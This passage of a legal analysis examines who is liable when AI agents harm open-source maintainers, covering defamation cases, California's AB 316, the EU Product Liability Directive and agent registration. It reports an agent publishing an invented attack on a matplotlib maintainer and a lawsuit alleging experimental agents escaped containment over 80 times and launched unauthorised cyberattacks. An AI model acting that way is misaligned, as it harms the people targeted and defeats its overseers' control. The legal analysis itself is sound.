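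If a court treated him as a public figure, he would have difficulty proving actual malice. Recklessness here means that the defendant seriously doubted the statement was true, and someone who hasn't read a post can't doubt any particular sentence in it. Operators therefore have a perverse incentive not to read drafts, because publishing one despite doubts is legally riskier than publishing it unread. Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as evidence of actual malice, but "you respond, dont ask me" sounds more like indifference.

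The agent's records might show that it had invented a detail, but they probably wouldn't help the claimant either. Adams explains that when the defendant is an organisation, the claimant must show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. By the same reasoning, a claimant would have to show what the operator knew, not what was in the software.

Negligence fits the matplotlib case much better. The best-known ruling on it is *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia court in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely told him that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI and lost for three independent reasons: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, Walters couldn't prove fault, and he couldn't show any damage (Tedone, 2026).

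Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would generate false statements. According to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, the court replied that this reasoning would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and no one contradicted the testimony of OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in its efforts to prevent errors.

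A maintainer could avoid both problems. The maintainer would argue that this operator skipped a basic precaution, not that language models make mistakes. Someone who tells software to start a blog about its dealings with people and doesn't read the posts before they appear has taken much less care than OpenAI did. To show what a careful operator does, the maintainer could cite the advice in OpenClaw's own files to check before acting publicly, or call an expert who runs such agents.

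The other two reasons Walters lost are also weaker here. The journalist had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors, and within 90 minutes he knew the accusation was false. Rathbun's readers were strangers who came across a finished article, and some of them agreed with it. An operator could put a warning on an agent's blog, but it would do little for someone who saw only a quotation elsewhere. Walters also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. Shambaugh could at least describe the hours he spent on his reply, but he has written that the reply "has thankfully worked, for now", and protecting his reputation may have reduced the compensation he could claim.

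He could instead sue for ordinary negligence, arguing that the operator failed to supervise a dangerous tool. Courts are usually wary of claims that relabel defamation to avoid its limits, and ordinary negligence rarely covers distress or financial loss without physical injury or property damage. Negligence would be a much better fit for a case in which an agent wiped a project's server.

### Does it matter that the operator left the post online?

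The operator's excuse was weaker after the complaints arrived than before publication. *Starbuck v. Google* shows why notice matters. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says Google's AI tools repeatedly made up accusations about him, including that he had committed sexual assault and had a criminal record. He complained on X in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department received two letters from him in July and August 2025. He is suing over 22 statements that he says Google's AI made after those letters.

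On 24 July 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. The judge accepted that the people responsible for the AI's output might have received the letters and done nothing, which could be evidence of actual malice. But in Delaware a claim survives this stage if it could possibly succeed, and Starbuck still has to prove it.

Rathbun's operator had no such warning before the attack, as far as anyone knows, and courts generally judge a defendant's state of mind at the time of publication. Leaving the post online is therefore weaker evidence of actual malice, although Adams notes that a refusal to retract can support that inference. Under an older rule, people can also be liable if they knowingly and unreasonably fail to remove a defamatory notice from property they control, but it isn't clear how this applies to a website. The operator would be in a much worse position if the agent had published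 a second attack after the first complaint.

The Starbuck case also raises the question of whether an AI's account of itself is evidence. Starbuck says that Google's AI admitted to an engineered bias against him, a theory that *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls "sensational". The judge allowed the theory for now because nobody had yet examined how the AI produced the answer. A maintainer could likewise quote Rathbun's comment that its operator corrected it only after the attack. That might help start a case, but winning at trial would require the operator's actual messages.

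### Where the other cases stand

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a stronger claim for damages. It says that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. It is seeking more than $100 million. A federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. A volunteer maintainer's losses will rarely be so easy to count.

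Courts outside the US may be more receptive. A German court held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews, and Google is challenging the decision, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

GitHub would be hard to sue over the agent's blog because Section 230, a US law from 1996, generally protects websites from liability for what other people post. *Can AI Libel You?*, by Volokh and Bambauer, discusses claims against the company that made the AI and argues that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. The operator would also have trouble using the law, because it covers material from another person or organisation, and an agent is neither.

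### What California's AB 316 changes

In California, an agent's operator may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by the bill AB 316, has barred this argument since January 2026 for anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed someone. An analysis published by the California Legislature gives defamatory content as an example of a case in which defendants might have tried it.

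The change is smaller than it sounds, because the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which the defence had worked. Its example of an attempt came from Canada, where Air Canada's chatbot wrongly promised a passenger a discount. The airline told a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger C$812.02.

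AB 316 also leaves the claimant's work almost unchanged, since the claimant must still prove every element of the case. The final text lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and how much other people were at fault. Technology and business groups had worried that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system behaved.

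If Rathbun's operator were sued in California, they could no longer use the defence that the agent acted by itself. They could still argue that they took reasonable care and that nobody could have expected a coding agent to attack a person. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that courts may struggle with foreseeability when a system behaves unpredictably. Here, the instructions to blog and not to stand down make the operator's argument fairly weak. The operator could also blame the model provider or OpenClaw's developers for part of the harm.

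The law would help only if a court applied California law, which isn't guaranteed even when the company being sued is Californian. In the Delaware case, Google argued for Tennessee law because Starbuck lives in Tennessee.

### Does the EU's new directive cover reputational harm?

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive mostly would not help a maintainer in Shambaugh's position. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date.

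But it covers only death and physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. It doesn't cover reputational harm or purely financial loss. A maintainer who became clinically depressed after an attack might have a claim, but would still have to show that a defect in the product caused the illness. The directive makes this easier in complicated cases, because courts can order companies to disclose evidence and can sometimes presume that a product was defective.

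The directive is also aimed at manufacturers, so it normally doesn't cover an operator who merely uses an agent. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exemption that might apply to OpenClaw. A company that sells access to an AI model would be a more likely target. Claims for damaged reputation remain possible under national law, as in the German case against Google.

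### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the behaviour of its agents. His office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit alleges that experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times and launched unauthorised cyberattacks (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). It also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

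The case could become an important test of how much care a developer must take with agents that do things it didn't tell them to do. It is less useful for deciding whether a model provider should be liable for what a customer's agent does, because OpenAI ran these experiments itself and so was effectively both developer and operator. A finding that OpenAI monitored its agents too little might matter more for careless operators than for a company that supplied a model to one of them.

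A public nuisance is a harm to the community as a whole, and California is bringing this case on the public's behalf. Even a clear win wouldn't by itself compensate any maintainer, but it might encourage companies to stop agents earlier, which would help maintainers more than a lawsuit afterwards.

### Is wasted time a harm the law recognises?

Most maintainers in this report lost time rather than reputation, and they have little recourse for that under US law. Negligence law usually doesn't compensate purely financial losses, and a volunteer who spends an evening on a false bug report hasn't even lost wages.

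California's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former Intel employee had sent critical emails to thousands of the company's staff, and Intel complained that staff lost working time reading the emails and trying to block them. The court found that the emails had neither damaged Intel's computers nor interfered with how they worked, and that lost working time didn't count as harm to Intel's property. An unwanted pull request is an even weaker basis for a claim, since the project has opened a channel for receiving pull requests.

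A fraud claim might succeed against someone who invents a security flaw to collect a bounty, because the sender made a false claim for money and the maintainers spent hours on it believing it was real. But the maintainers would generally have to show that the sender knew the report was false or didn't care whether it was true, and Stenberg thought many of curl's reporters sincerely believed what a chatbot had told them.

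The sums are also too small to justify a lawsuit. At Contrast Security's rate of $72 an hour, the 1.5 to 12 hours that curl's team spent on a report would be worth $108 to $864, which would barely cover a lawyer's fee for drafting the first subpoena. An agent that sends hundreds of pull requests does more damage in total, but spreads it over many projects, none of which has much reason to sue. Limits on who can submit work are therefore a more realistic remedy than compensation.

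### Would registering agents and their owners help?

In February, Shambaugh called for rules that would require AI agents to identify themselves, make operators liable, allow people to trace an agent to its owner, and oblige platforms to enforce all this. He hadn't set out a detailed scheme at the time, but one could work much like car number plates.

An operator would first prove their identity to a platform or an independent registry. The registry would give the agent a public identifier and a secret digital key. The agent's software would use the key to sign each pull request, comment or post, and the platform would check the signature and display a label showing that an agent wrote it, without naming the operator. If someone complained, the platform could contact the operator or suspend every account under that identifier, and a court could order the registry to reveal the operator's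 name.

In the matplotlib case, such a registry could have delivered Shambaugh's complaint to the operator the same day and spared Shambaugh most of the subpoenas. It wouldn't have shown whether the operator ordered the attack. To show that, operators would also have to keep records of their instructions, which is a much bigger demand.

Privacy is a serious objection to a registry of operators' real names. Many programmers contribute under pseudonyms for good reasons, such as an abusive former partner or a repressive government, and some of them may want to use agents too. A registry would attract hackers and officials. Requiring a court order to look up a name would protect people from casual curiosity, but not from a leak. Alternatively, anonymous operators could buy insurance, so that victims could be paid without anyone learning a name.

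Evasion is harder to deal with. The system works only if the platform knows that an account belongs to an agent, and an unregistered agent with an ordinary account looks like a person. Checking every human user's identity would help, but it would greatly reduce everyone's privacy, and a verified person could still hand their login to an agent. Trying to identify agents by their writing doesn't work well either. In the comments under Shambaugh's post about the operator, one reader accused another of being an AI agent. The accused commenter admitted that AI had generated the comment but insisted that he was human.

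Any scheme that relies on AI companies to attach the identifier fails for locally run models, because no company is involved when the model runs. This is a good reason to register accounts instead of models. GitHub could require a signature from an agent wherever its model runs. But an operator could still publish an attack on a private website, where no platform would check for a signature.

Registration would therefore be most effective at controlling operators who are careless but not trying to hide. Rathbun's operator is a borderline case, since the agent was open about being an AI but the operator stayed anonymous. Platforms could encourage registration by giving registered agents access that others don't get. For example, a project that welcomes agents could accept pull requests only from those with a verified owner.
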